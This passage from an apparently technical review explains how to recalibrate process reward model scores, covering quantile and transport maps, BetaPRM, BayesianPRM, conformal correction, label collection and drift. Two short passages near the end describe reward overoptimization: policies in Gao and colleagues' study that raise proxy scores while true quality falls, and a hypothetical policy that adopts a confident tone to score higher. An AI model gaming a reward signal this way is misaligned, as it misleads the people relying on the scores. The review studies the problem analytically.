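Crossing is easy to repair by sorting the outputs. If two levels $\beta_1 < \beta_2$ have predictions $r_1 > r_2$, swapping the predictions lowers their total pinball loss by $(\beta_2-\beta_1)(r_1-r_2)$, whatever the target is. For example, if the 10% output is 0.5 and the median output is 0.4, the swap lowers the loss by 0.04. Sorting therefore never increases the total pinball loss, and interpolation gives the levels between the outputs. Neither sorting nor interpolation gives a 5% quantile when 10% is the lowest level in training. For that, the model has to predict a whole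 distribution.

### Quantiles as a transport map

Ma and colleagues do this with optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. On a line, with squared distance as the cost, the cheapest plan keeps points in order. If $a<b$ and the destinations are $c<d$, then

$$(a-c)^2+(b-d)^2 = (a-d)^2+(b-c)^2-2(b-a)(d-c),$$

so sending $a$ to $c$ and $b$ to $d$ always costs less than the reverse.

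Suppose the starting points are all the levels from 0 to 1, evenly spread, and the destinations are five equally common success probabilities: 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The transport map sends the lowest fifth of the levels to 0.1, the next fifth to 0.3, and so on. This map is the quantile function, so it sends level 0.5 to the median, 0.6.

The map also has to depend on the partial solution, which the hidden state $h$ of the process reward model (PRM) represents. Ma and colleagues use a network $g(\beta,h)$ whose architecture makes it convex in the level $\beta$ but leaves its dependence on $h$ unrestricted. The predicted quantile is the slope

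$$Q(\beta\mid h)=\frac{\partial g(\beta,h)}{\partial\beta}.$$

The slope of a convex function never decreases, so the quantiles can't cross, whatever weights the network has. An engineer can query the quantile at any level, and the average of $Q$ over all levels is the mean success probability.

The transport problem can be rewritten as a minimization over one such network and a maximization over another, so training alternates between the two. A small network first compresses the hidden state, which has thousands of entries. The PRM's weights stay fixed. To decide when to stop, Ma and colleagues compute the fraction of held-out labels below each predicted quantile and keep the version whose fractions are closest to the intended levels.

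They describe the starting distribution inconsistently, sometimes as the PRM's raw scores and sometimes as evenly spread levels. The quantile interpretation requires the evenly spread levels. Raw scores would give only one starting point for a given $h$, because a PRM's final hidden state determines its score.

### Results for six policies

Ma and colleagues compared the transport map with the raw scores of the Qwen PRM and with their quantile regression baseline, a linear layer on the same hidden states:

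| Policy and test set | Brier: raw | Brier: linear layer | Brier: transport | ECE: raw | ECE: linear layer | ECE: transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH500 | 0.352 | 0.231 | 0.073 | 0.440 | 0.384 | 0.077 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 0.323 | 0.217 | 0.201 | 0.388 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, MATH500 | 0.245 | 0.174 | 0.140 | 0.283 | 0.048 | 0.131 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH500 | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.084 | 0.171 | 0.087 | 0.028 |
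| R1-Llama-8B, MATH500 | 0.194 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.211 | 0.108 | 0.052 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 0.174 | 0.137 | 0.123 | 0.188 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AIME | 0.449 | 0.269 | 0.018 | 0.575 | 0.514 | 0.088 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME | 0.506 | 0.320 | 0.231 | 0.617 | 0.551 | 0.401 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, AIME | 0.596 | 0.334 | 0.211 | 0.684 | 0.517 | 0.340 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, AIME | 0.489 | 0.285 | 0.182 | 0.564 | 0.473 | 0.301 |
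| R1-Llama-8B, AIME | 0.704 | 0.275 | 0.292 | 0.765 | 0.416 | 0.396 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, AIME | 0.716 | 0.301 | 0.295 | 0.770 | 0.433 | 0.423 |

Transport reduced both errors in every row, cutting the Brier score by an average of 44% on MATH500 and 66% on AIME.

The MATH500 figures are too favourable because the metrics cover the same 500 questions used for recalibration. Ma and colleagues trained on 80% of these questions and used the rest for validation, so none were held out for testing. This probably also favours transport over the baseline, because a flexible network can memorize more than a linear layer can.

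The transport map's remaining errors are large on the AIME questions, which were not used to fit it. Predicting zero for every partial solution would give an ECE of roughly 0.004 to 0.14, depending on the policy. The map's ECE is higher than this baseline's for all six policies. It removed much of the overestimation on AIME but left most of the scores far too high.

With other PRMs, the gains were smaller or negative. Transport lowered ReasonEval's average Brier score by 18% on MATH500 and 44% on AIME. It lowered Math-Shepherd's average score by 6% on MATH500 but raised it by 52% on AIME, where the results were worst for the two R1 policies. For R1-Llama-8B, the score rose from 0.175 to 0.428.

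Ma and colleagues explain that recalibration can't recover a signal that the PRM lacks. A lack of signal could explain why the scores didn't improve, but not why they became so much worse. The R1 policies solve most MATH problems and few AIME problems, so a likely cause is that the map predicted MATH-level success rates on AIME.

### Why the quantile baseline does so badly

The baseline's ECE for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME is 0.514 after recalibration. Park and colleagues reported 0.236 for the same policy before recalibration and 0.004 after. Part of the gap arises because the baseline doesn't fine-tune the PRM.

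The rest comes from the raw scores, which differ on AIME as they do on MATH500. Ma and colleagues measured a raw ECE of 0.575 for this policy on AIME, more than twice Park and colleagues' figure. They also list 90 problems for 2024 and 2025, 60 of them from 2025, although the AIME has only 30 problems a year. If each 2025 problem appears twice, the average gap could rise by at most about a third, to roughly 0.32, so double counting can't explain 0.575. The two teams may have formatted the PRM's input differently or read its score at a different position, but neither paper settles this.

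Transport's Brier score and ECE use the mean of the predicted distribution, while the baseline's use the median. This favours transport on the Brier score, for which the mean is the best prediction. Averaging the baseline's 11 outputs would have removed this mismatch.

Transport also had the lower pinball loss, by 37% on MATH500 and 34% on AIME, and that measure doesn't depend on the choice between mean and median. In theory, both methods target the quantile function, because minimizing the pinball loss at every level also gives that function. But transport passes the hidden states through a nonlinear network and the baseline doesn't, so the advantage may come from the larger network instead of from transport. A fair test would give the baseline the same network and sort its outputs.

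After recalibration, Park and colleagues' fine-tuned PRMs have lower absolute Brier scores than transport for all six policies on both test sets. The comparison is loose because the raw scores differ, but there is no evidence yet that a transport map on fixed hidden states can match a fine-tuned PRM. Rollout noise in the labels also makes transport's predicted ranges too wide.

### A beta distribution trained in from the start

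BetaPRM, the model of Li and colleagues, accounts for the rollout noise but restricts the shape of the distribution. It describes each partial solution by a mean $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$. The mean is the usual score from the Yes and No logits. An extra linear layer on the hidden state produces $\kappa$, and a smooth function keeps it positive. The beta distribution then has parameters $a=\mu\kappa$ and $b=(1-\mu)\kappa$, and its standard deviation is

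$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}.$$

Two partial solutions can both have a mean of 0.7, one with $\kappa = 4$ and a standard deviation of 0.20, the other with $\kappa = 50$ and a standard deviation of 0.06. Together, $\mu$ and $\kappa$ determine every quantile, and the quantiles are always in order.

Two numbers can't describe every distribution, though. Suppose that 60% of similar-looking partial solutions have a success probability of 0.9 and the other 40% have a success probability of 0. The beta distribution with the same mean and spread is U-shaped, with most of its weight very close to 0 or 1, so its upper quantiles are too high. A transport map could in principle place the weight at 0 and 0.9.

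To the loss on the observed counts, Li and colleagues add a penalty for each partial solution with $K$ successes in $N$ rollouts,

$$0.05\,\left|\mu-\frac{K}{N}\right|\kappa,$$

and hold $\mu$ fixed in this term, so that it changes only the concentration. They want $\kappa$ to be low when the mean disagrees with the evidence and high when the two agree. But the penalty can only push $\kappa$ down, because it is never negative.

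The penalty also counts rollout noise as disagreement. If every partial solution in a group has a success probability of exactly 0.5 and the model predicts 0.5, the fraction of 16 rollouts that succeed still differs from 0.5 by 0.10 on average. The count loss alone would make $\kappa$ as large as possible, since there is no real spread. With the penalty, the best $\kappa$ is about 20 by a rough calculation, which means a standard deviation of about 0.11, so the penalty brings back some of the false spread that the count loss removes.

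It does seem to help in choosing answers. Without it, best-of-16 accuracy fell by an average of 1.0 percentage points over four benchmarks. Li and colleagues score each answer by averaging $\mu$ over its steps and subtracting a penalty proportional to the fraction of steps with a large standard deviation. This beat a standard PRM by 1.3 to 3.4 points on average, depending on which of four base models they trained. They picked the size of the penalty and the cut-off for a large standard deviation from 15 combinations. If they used the benchmark questions to pick, some of the gain comes from that choice.

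Qiao and colleagues later trained both kinds of PRM on InternVL3-8B, one of the same four base models. They used a different policy and partly different benchmarks, and found a smaller gain, 55.7% against 55.0%. They also found BetaPRM slightly worse calibrated than the standard PRM, so the concentration looks more useful for ranking answers than for correcting probabilities. Li and colleagues didn't measure calibration. Their model detected wrong steps about as well as a standard PRM.

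BetaPRM has to be part of the PRM's training, so it isn't a recalibration map. For base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, training took about 48 hours on four A100 GPUs and used 3.2 million labelled steps. BetaPRM also requires the counts $K$ and $N$, which most datasets don't keep. Li and colleagues knew of only one public dataset that keeps them, VisualPRM400K-v1.1, so they tested the method on problems with images.

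### An ensemble tilted towards low scores

BetaPRM still predicts the success of the policy that produced its labels. BayesianPRM, the method of Qiao and colleagues, is meant to correct both the PRM's own errors and the overestimation that appears when a weaker policy writes the solutions. It works as follows:

1. Train 20 small output networks, called heads, on top of one shared language model, using log loss and 80% of the labelled data. Each head's logit includes the output of a fixed random network, which stops the heads from all making the same predictions.
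2. Freeze the heads and use the other 20% of the data to train a network that gives each head a weight. It reads the hidden state and the 20 predictions. The loss rewards weight on heads that make the observed rollout counts likely, and penalizes departures from equal weights.
3. For a new partial solution, multiply the weight of each head by $e^{-r_m/0.05}$, where $r_m$ is that head's prediction. Rescale the weights to add up to 1 and take the weighted average of the predictions.

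The last step tilts the average towards the lower predictions. Suppose two heads predict 0.5 and 0.7 and have equal weights. The tilt multiplies the lower head's relative weight by $e^{4}$, or about 55, and the score falls from 0.60 to 0.504. If the heads predict 0.60 and 0.61 instead, the score falls by only 0.0005.

So the correction is large only where the heads disagree. That makes sense for the PRM's own errors, since heads tend to disagree on unfamiliar problems, but it fits the policy difference less well. All the heads learn from the same labels, so they can all predict 0.8 for a partial solution that a weaker policy would finish only 40% of the time. The tilt would leave that score almost unchanged. A weighted average also can't fall below the lowest head's prediction.

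Every head estimates the mean success probability, so the distribution formed by the 20 weighted predictions reflects uncertainty about that mean. Quantile regression estimates a different distribution. With unlimited data, the heads should all give the same prediction, even for a group in which half the partial solutions are hopeless and half are nearly certain to succeed. Qiao and colleagues use only the final average as the score.

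They tested this score on MathVision, MathVerse (image-only part), MathVista and MMStar, with InternVL3-8B as the policy. ECE was lower than with a standard PRM on all four benchmarks, by 0.11, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.05 respectively.

In an appendix, they also ran the method in the test of quantile regression described earlier, for which the policy itself produced the labels for the held-out 20%. The table combines both experiments, averaged over the four benchmarks:

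| Method | Policy behind the held-out labels | Brier score | ECE | ACE | Best-of-16 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PRM | no held-out fit | 0.209 | 0.257 | 0.207 | 55.0% |
| BayesianPRM | those of the original dataset | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.168 | 56.5% |
| Quantile regression | the one under test | 0.167 | 0.187 | 0.173 | 56.0% |
| BayesianPRM | the one under test | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 | 56.8% |

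BayesianPRM was better calibrated than quantile regression on every benchmark when both used labels from the policy being scored. But the labels mattered at least as much as the method. Switching to that policy's labels lowered BayesianPRM's Brier score by 0.050, while switching from a standard PRM to BayesianPRM without them lowered it by 0.036. With labels from other policies, BayesianPRM was only about as well calibrated as quantile regression with labels from the policy being scored. The weighting network can use that policy's labels to learn which heads suit it, information that the tilt can't provide.

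The accuracy gains call for more caution because Qiao and colleagues chose the strengths of the weighting and the tilt by comparing average best-of-16 accuracy on the same four benchmarks. Averaging the 20 heads without either adjustment gave 55.4%, so the two together added about one percentage point. Accuracy on MMStar was higher with a weaker tilt than the one they chose, which suggests that the right strength depends on the problems.

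Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the tilt only lowers scores. Overestimates made up 93% of the standard PRM's squared error with InternVL3-8B, and 89% in a second test with Qwen3-VL-8B as the policy. Neither test covers a PRM that is too pessimistic, where the tilt should make the scores worse. They also left out the transport method because its code wasn't public, so nobody has yet compared all these methods on the same data.

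### A held-out correction with a guarantee

None of these models guarantees that a predicted 10% quantile is below the true value nine times out of ten. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) adds such a guarantee to any quantile model by using held-out data to correct its output. In the paper's experiments, uncorrected intervals from neural networks sometimes contained the true value far less often than intended.

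For a PRM, the useful version corrects only the lower quantile, because the main concern is overestimation. Let $\hat q(x)$ be the predicted lower quantile for partial solution $x$, and let $\alpha$ be the allowed error rate. Take $n$ held-out partial solutions with observed success rates $p_i$ and compute how far each prediction was too high:

$$E_i = \hat q(x_i) - p_i.$$

Sort these errors and find the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. Subtract it from every future prediction.

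Suppose nine held-out questions give errors of −0.40, −0.35, −0.30, −0.22, −0.15, −0.10, −0.02, 0.05 and 0.12. The predicted 10% quantile was too high for two of the nine. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the position is $10 \times 0.9 = 9$, so the correction is the ninth-smallest error, 0.12. Subtracting it lowers a predicted quantile of 0.30 to 0.18. If the predicted quantiles had been too low, the correction would have been negative and would have raised them.

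The proof uses only the ranks of the errors. If the new question and the nine others come from the same source in random order, each of the ten errors is equally likely to be the largest. The corrected bound fails only if the new error exceeds 0.12, which would make it the largest of the ten. The chance of that is at most 1 in 10 however bad the quantile model is, though a bad model makes the bounds less informative.

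To predict a range instead of a lower bound, Romano and colleagues use the larger of the errors at the lower and upper ends, and move both ends by the same amount. If no two errors are equal, the range contains the true value with probability between $1-\alpha$ and $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$. On simulated data with a 90% target, their ranges averaged 1.99 in width, compared with 2.91 for a method that gives every case the same width. Both methods' ranges contained the true value about 91% of the time.

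A PRM scores partial solutions, and those for the same question resemble each other, so the argument holds only if we use one per question or otherwise treat each question as a single case. The guarantee applies to the observed fraction of successful rollouts, not to the true success probability. It also requires the held-out questions to come from the same source as the new ones, so a correction fitted on MATH has no guarantee on AIME.

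Even for questions from the same source, the guarantee only holds on average. Suppose 90% of questions are easy, and the bound holds for all of them but fails for all of the hard 10%. This still satisfies a 90% guarantee. The proof can't rule this out because it treats the new question as a random draw, not as a fixed one. *Modelling Territorial Dynamics through Statistical Mechanics* (2025), which applies the method to population data, also states that the guarantee generally doesn't extend to every fixed input.

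The average also runs over possible held-out sets. With only nine questions in a set, about one set in ten gives a correction whose bound holds for less than 77% of new questions. Other sets give overly cautious corrections, which bring the average back up.

Park and colleagues use the one-sided version to prove a guarantee for sampling budgets. They state it for a given question, but their proof starts from a guarantee that holds on average over questions, so it supports only an average result. They also leave their predicted quantiles uncorrected in the experiments, and their theorem allows for an error rate above the nominal 10%.

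An engineer can get closer to a guarantee for each question by fitting a separate correction for each group, such as each difficulty level. The bound then holds on average within every group. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each group needs at least nine held-out questions for the correction to exist, and many more for it to be stable. Alaa, Hussain and Sontag (2023), in *Conformalized Unconditional Quantile Regression*, avoid fixed groups by correcting for a hypothetical population of questions concentrated around the new one. Their guarantee applies on average to questions similar to the new one, so it is more relevant than an average over all questions, but it is still not a guarantee for a single question.

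## Held-out data: labels, sample size, splits and refitting

All of these maps and corrections require labelled answers that were not used to train the scorer. Collecting these labels is often the main work of recalibration. A map fitted to them can stop working when the questions, the policy or the method for choosing answers changes.

### Why the scorer's training data won't do

A scorer usually separates right answers from wrong ones better on its training data than on new data. *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) describes the extreme case, in which a model ranks all its training cases correctly. A sigmoid fitted to those cases becomes a step from 0 to 1, so it gives almost every new prediction a probability near 0 or 1.

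For many verifiers, fitting on the training data would do nothing at all. Suppose the last layer computes each logit as $s_i = w\cdot h_i + c$ from a hidden state $h_i$, and training has fully minimized the log loss. The derivatives with respect to $w$ and $c$ are then zero:

$$\sum_i (p_i-y_i)\,h_i = 0, \qquad \sum_i (p_i-y_i) = 0.$$

Multiplying the first equation by $w$ and the second by $c$, and adding them, gives $\sum_i s_i(p_i-y_i)=0$. This equation and the second one are the conditions for the best Platt map, and the verifier's own probabilities already satisfy both. Platt scaling on the training answers with plain labels therefore returns $a=1$ and $b=0$, no matter how overconfident the verifier is on new answers.

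Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, makes the result worse. It keeps $w$ smaller than the value that best fits the training labels, so the fitted slope is above 1 and the map makes the scores more confident. Training usually stops before the minimum, so the slope won't be exactly 1, but it will still reflect the scorer's performance on answers it was trained on.

The questions should be new to the policy too. A policy probably solves a question it has trained on more often than a new one of the same difficulty, so the labels from such questions will be too high. Park and colleagues took their 500 recalibration questions from the training set of MATH, which developers of mathematics models often train on. This may be another reason why their recalibrated scores still overestimated success on MATH500.

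### Which labels to collect

For an outcome verifier, the label records whether the answer is correct. These labels are easy to collect for mathematics problems with known answers and programs with tests, but automatic checkers make mistakes. Suppose a checker rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 2% of wrong ones. Answers with a 99% chance of being correct then get a positive label only 94% of the time. A calibration map fitted to these labels would rarely output more than 0.95, so a system requiring 97% confidence would accept almost nothing.

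The grading rule also has to match the one used later. In the study by Alves and Vermeersch, each training question had one accepted reference answer, while the validation questions had 1.7 on average. This more lenient grading raised the share of validation answers marked correct from 74% to 81%. It also accounted for about half of the classifier's reliability error, which is the squared calibration error in the Brier score.

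For a preference reward model, the label is one person's choice between two answers, not a majority vote. If 60% of people prefer answer A, a majority of five raters prefers it 68% of the time, so a map fitted to majority votes would give probabilities too extreme for a single person.

Rollout labels for a process reward model (PRM) take the most compute to produce. Park and colleagues' procedure uses roughly 640,000 rollouts, each of which generates only the remaining steps of a 20-step solution, an average of 9.5. Together the rollouts contain about 6 million steps, 76 times as many as the original 4,000 solutions.

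A map that uses only the score doesn't need these extra rollouts. Each original solution is already one rollout from every partial solution it contains, so you can use its final answer to label each of them 1 or 0. These labels are very noisy but correct on average, which is enough for Platt scaling or isotonic regression. Quantile regression can't use them, because the pinball loss needs success rates. The labels are also far from independent, since all 20 partial solutions from one solution share the same outcome.

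### How many labels a map needs

The standard error formula for rollouts also applies to the observed success rate in a bin of independent answers. With 50 answers and a true success rate of 0.8, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{50}} = 0.057.$$

The observed rate will therefore usually fall somewhere between 0.69 and 0.91. Halving the error takes four times as many answers.

This noise also affects tests of a finished map. Suppose a perfectly calibrated scorer's scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and an engineer tests it on 500 answers in ten bins of 50. Chance alone then produces an ECE of about 0.045. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, recommend an estimator from meteorology that subtracts the expected noise from the squared gap in each bin:

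$$(\bar p_b-\bar y_b)^2 - \frac{\bar y_b(1-\bar y_b)}{n_b-1}.$$

For a bin of 50 answers with an average prediction of 0.80 and an observed rate of 0.74, the squared gap is 0.0036 and the noise term is 0.0039. Subtracting the noise term from the squared gap gives a value slightly below zero, so the six-point gap is not evidence of miscalibration.

Maps with fewer parameters need fewer labels. If a map has the right shape, fitting its $k$ parameters to $n$ independent labels raises the expected log loss on new data by about $k/(2n)$, a standard result in statistics. With 200 labels, the increase is about 0.005 for Platt scaling and 0.025 for ten-bin histogram binning. Platt scaling lowered the log loss from 0.80 to 0.50 in the earlier example of an overconfident verifier, so an increase of 0.005 hardly matters in that case. It can matter for a scorer that is already nearly calibrated.

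The same formula gives a rough estimate of how many labels a flexible map needs to outperform Platt scaling. Suppose the true curve isn't a sigmoid, and the mismatch adds 0.01 to Platt scaling's log loss, while ten bins fit the curve well. The bins have eight more parameters, so they do better once $8/(2n)$ is below 0.01, which requires more than 400 labels. If the mismatch adds only 0.002, the bins need more than 2,000 labels.

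Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana compared Platt scaling with isotonic regression on eight classification problems. They trained ten kinds of classifier on 4,000 cases per problem and calibrated them on separate samples, typically of 1,000 cases. Isotonic regression overfitted more than Platt scaling and did worse when calibration data were scarce. The usual rule of thumb from their learning curves is that isotonic regression performs as well as Platt scaling once there are around 1,000 calibration cases.

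Verifiers may need more held-out data before isotonic regression outperforms Platt scaling. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that Platt scaling's sigmoid pushed the predictions of well-calibrated neural networks away from 0 and 1, but fitting the sigmoid on log-odds instead of probabilities removes this problem.

Kumar and colleagues give bounds on the number of labels needed for a calibration error of $\varepsilon$. Platt scaling and similar maps need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels, if some map of that form is accurate enough. Histogram binning with $B$ bins needs on the order of $B/\varepsilon^2$. For an error of 0.05 and ten bins, these come to 400 and 4,000 labels, leaving out constants that could be large.

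Smooth maps have another drawback, which is that their remaining error is hard to measure. After Platt scaling of an image classifier, Kumar and colleagues measured an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as high. Their own method, the scaling-binning calibrator, makes the error measurable by giving the map a fixed set of outputs:

1. Fit a smooth map, such as Platt scaling, to labelled cases.
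2. Apply it to a second set of cases, and choose bins that each hold the same number of them.
3. Apply it to a third set, and replace every output in a bin with the average output there.

The averages in the last step vary much less than averages of 0-or-1 labels, so the method needs only on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2 + B$ cases. On a standard image dataset, its calibration error was 35% lower than that of histogram binning. Only the first step uses labels, so an engineer with few labels could use them all there and use unlabelled answers, which are easy to generate with a language model, for the other two steps. The drawback is that answers in the same bin get the same score.

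For a scorer moved to a new domain, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) recommends collecting 50 to 200 labelled examples, citing a finding that about 50 can restore most of a model's calibration. This is plausible if the scores are far off. With 50 labels, the estimated average success rate is typically off by about five percentage points, so recalibration can remove most of a 25-point error but can't reliably correct a three-point error.

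### Many answers to one question

These counts assume independent cases, but a policy's answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together. With $m$ questions, $k$ answers to each, and a success probability $q$ that differs between questions, the variance of the observed success rate is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(q)}{m} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}{mk}.$$

Collecting more answers per question shrinks only the second term. Suppose the policy has a 1% chance of success on half of the questions and a 50% chance on the other half. Eight answers to each of 500 questions give 4,000 labels, but they estimate the overall success rate only about as precisely as 1,245 independent answers would. With 64 answers per question, the 32,000 labels are still equivalent to only about 1,530 independent answers. If each label costs the same, labelling one answer to each of 4,000 questions is a much better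 use of the money than labelling many answers to each of 500.

The calculation is for the overall success rate, which mainly determines the intercept of a Platt map. If a scorer already gives lower scores to answers on hard questions, the remaining errors are less correlated and the loss is smaller.

Answers to the same question should also all go in either the fitting set or the test set. Otherwise, a fine-tuned PRM, or another map that reads the text, could memorize a question's success rate during fitting, which would lower its test error without improving its predictions on new questions. Platt scaling has too few parameters to memorize questions, but its test error would still be too low, because both sets would contain the same easy and hard questions. This is why the MATH500 results of Ma and colleagues are too favourable.

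### Cross-fitting

When labels are scarce, setting some aside for testing leaves few for fitting the map. Cross-fitting uses every label for both fitting and testing. The engineer divides the questions into ten groups, or folds, fits a map on nine of them and applies it to the tenth, repeating this until each fold has been left out once. Every answer then has a recalibrated score from a map that didn't use its label. The engineer measures the error on all these scores together, then fits the final map on all the data.

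Alves and Vermeersch tested Platt scaling this way on 10,705 answers. The ECE of their hidden-state classifier fell from 0.22 to 0.006. They stratified the folds by correctness, so each fold had the same share of correct answers, but they don't mention keeping questions about the same passage in the same fold. Because Platt scaling fits only two parameters and they had so many answers, any leak between folds is probably small.

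If stratification gives every fold the same success rate, the cross-fitted ECE can't show the error that comes from estimating that rate. With 10,705 answers, the standard error of the success rate is 0.4 percentage points, similar in size to the reported ECE. With 200 answers, it would be 2.8 points.

Cross-fitting can also show whether a threshold was set using enough data. Alves and Vermeersch chose thresholds at which 97% of the accepted answers were correct. With a simpler classifier, which read only the text of the passage, question and answer, 94.2% of the accepted answers in the left-out folds were correct, so errors were almost twice as common as intended. That threshold accepted only 2.8% of the answers, or about 300. A 97% target allows only nine errors among 300 answers, so a few lucky cases can move the threshold a long way. The hidden-state classifier accepted 38% of the answers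 at the same target and reached 97% on the left-out folds.

### When only the base rate changes

A map can be accurate when fitted and wrong later. The simplest cause is a change in the base rate $\pi$. In the earlier derivation of Platt scaling, the log-odds were the sum of $\text{logit}\,\pi$ and a term that depends only on how the scores are distributed among correct answers and among wrong ones. If the base rate changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ and both distributions stay the same, the slope of the Platt map doesn't change and the new intercept is

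$$b' = b + \text{logit}(\pi') - \text{logit}(\pi).$$

If the base rate falls from 50% to 20%, every log-odds falls by 1.39. A recalibrated probability of 0.80 becomes 0.50, and 0.95 becomes 0.83. Subtracting 1.39 from the log-odds also corrects the output of any other recalibration map, except where an isotonic step is exactly 0 or 1.

Some training methods create a base-rate error of a known size. Alves and Vermeersch gave each correct answer a weight of about 1/3 when training their classifier, because correct answers were three times as common as wrong ones. This is equivalent to training with a base rate of 50% instead of the real 75%. The classifier's log-odds are therefore too low by $\text{logit}(0.75) = 1.10$, and adding 1.10 corrects this part of the error without new labels.

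Score distributions usually also change on new kinds of questions. When Alves and Vermeersch applied the same classifier to six other datasets, the base rate fell from 81% to 65%, and accuracy among answers scored above 0.5 fell from 95% to 88%. They say their data don't separate the effects of the base rate and the changed scores, but the published figures allow a rough check.

On the original data, 76% of correct answers scored above 0.5, and an accuracy of 95% implies that about 17% of wrong answers did too. If only the base rate had changed, accuracy above the cut-off would have been

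$$\frac{0.65\times0.76}{0.65\times0.76+0.35\times0.17} \approx 0.89,$$

which is close to the observed 88%. But on the new datasets only 63% of the correct answers scored above 0.5, so the scores had changed too. The base-rate correction alone would have left many correct answers with probabilities that were too low.

This matters when estimating the new base rate, $\pi'$, without labels. If the score distributions haven't changed, the fraction of new answers above the cut-off is $u = 0.76\pi' + 0.17(1-\pi')$. On the new datasets $u$ was about 0.47, which gives $\pi' \approx 0.50$, but the true base rate was 0.65. Labelling 100 random answers would have given an estimate with a standard error of just under five percentage points.

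### Selected answers

A map fitted on random answers can also fail on the answer that best-of-N selects. In an example with the same two kinds of prompt, half have a success rate of 1% and half have 50%. Suppose the scorer gives only high and low scores, and that every correct answer and 5% of wrong answers score high. Among random answers, 25.5% are correct and score high, and 3.7% are wrong and score high. A random answer that scores high therefore has an 87% chance of being correct.

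Now let the policy write $N$ answers to each prompt, and let the system pick one of the high-scoring answers at random:

| N | High-scoring winners from hard prompts | High-scoring winners that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 87% |
| 4 | 19% | 81% |
| 16 | 38% | 65% |
| 64 | 50% | 56% |

With one answer per prompt, hard prompts rarely produce a high score, so most high scores come from easy prompts. With 64 answers per prompt, 98% of hard prompts produce at least one high-scoring answer, usually a wrong one. Half of the high-scoring winners then come from hard prompts, and only 17% of the high-scoring answers to hard prompts are correct, compared with 95% for easy prompts.

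Selection doesn't change these two percentages. If the answers to a prompt are independent, then once we know the prompt and the winner's score, we learn nothing more from the other scores about whether the winner is correct. A map calibrated separately for every prompt would therefore stay calibrated for the winners. Selection miscalibrates a pooled map by changing the mix of prompts at each score.

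An engineer could add an input that indicates how hard the prompt is, such as the share of its sampled answers that score high. In the example, about 34 of the 64 answers to an easy prompt score high, but only about four of the answers to a hard one do, so this share would distinguish easy prompts from hard ones almost perfectly.

A simpler solution is to run best-of-N on held-out questions, label only the winners, and fit the map to those. This takes one label per question, and the labels are independent. But the map applies only to that value of $N$. In the example, a map fitted to best-of-64 winners would assign 56% to best-of-4 winners, 81% of which are correct.

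### Drift during reinforcement learning

During reinforcement learning, a policy's answers change as it learns to score higher, but the recalibration map stays fixed. Roitman warns that this change invalidates maps fitted at earlier checkpoints, but gives no measurements.

In theory, the damage could be limited. The usual objective rewards high scores and penalizes departures from the original policy. At its exact optimum, each answer's new probability is its original probability multiplied by $e^{s/\beta}$ and rescaled, where $s$ is the raw score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Answers to the same prompt with the same score therefore keep their relative probabilities, so the fraction of them that are correct stays the same, as in best-of-N. Only the mix of prompts at each score changes.

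Real training doesn't reach this optimum, because a policy can't adjust the probability of each answer separately. If a confident tone raises the score, the policy may adopt that tone everywhere, including in wrong answers it would almost never have written before. Many of the new answers may also score higher than anything in the held-out data, so a fitted map would have to extrapolate.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured something close to this drift. They trained policies against small reward models and used a larger reward model as the standard of true quality. The small models' scores kept rising during training, while the larger model's scores rose at first and then fell. An increasing map fitted early in training would have predicted that quality kept improving. They measured average quality, though, so their results don't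 give the size of the calibration error.

Drift can also make an old map too pessimistic. In Park and colleagues' tests on MATH500, raw PRM scores tended to overestimate success less for stronger policies. Those policies were different models rather than stages of one training run, but if training makes a weak policy much better, its real success rates could similarly move closer to the PRM's optimistic scores. A map fitted to the weak policy would then lower the scores too far.

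The direction is hard to predict, so the map needs testing on fresh labels at later checkpoints. With 200 labelled answers, one per question, and a success rate near 80%, the observed rate has a standard error of 2.8 points. If the average recalibrated score differs from the observed rate by more than about six points, that is good evidence that the map is out of date.

### Refitting and online updates

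If labels are scarce, an engineer can keep the old slope and refit only the intercept $b$ so that the average prediction matches the new success rate. This corrects for a change in the base rate and needs fewer labels than refitting both parameters. With a few hundred labels, refitting both is usually safe.

Including older labels makes the estimate less variable but more out of date. Suppose the correct intercept drifts steadily by 1 unit of log-odds per 1,000 labels, and $p(1-p)$ averages 0.15. An intercept fitted to the latest $n$ labels has a variance of about $6.7/n$ and lags behind the correct value by $n/2000$. The expected squared error is smallest with about 240 labels. If the drift is ten times slower, the error is smallest with about 1,100.

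The map can also change after each label. Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, treat the fit as online logistic regression on the log-odds. In the simplest version, each outcome $y$ moves the parameters a small step $\eta$ against the gradient of the log loss:

$$a \leftarrow a - \eta\,s\,(p-y), \qquad b \leftarrow b - \eta\,(p-y).$$

Suppose $a=1$, $b=0$ and $\eta=0.05$, and an answer with log-odds of 1.5 turns out to be wrong. Its predicted probability was 0.82, so $b$ falls to −0.04 and $a$ to 0.94. Gupta and Ramdas use a faster variant, the online Newton step, which uses past gradients to adjust the size and direction of each step. Earlier, *Better Boosting with Bandits for Online Learning* (2020) updated a sigmoid one small batch at a time, keeping running counts of positive and negative cases to compute Platt's smoothed targets.

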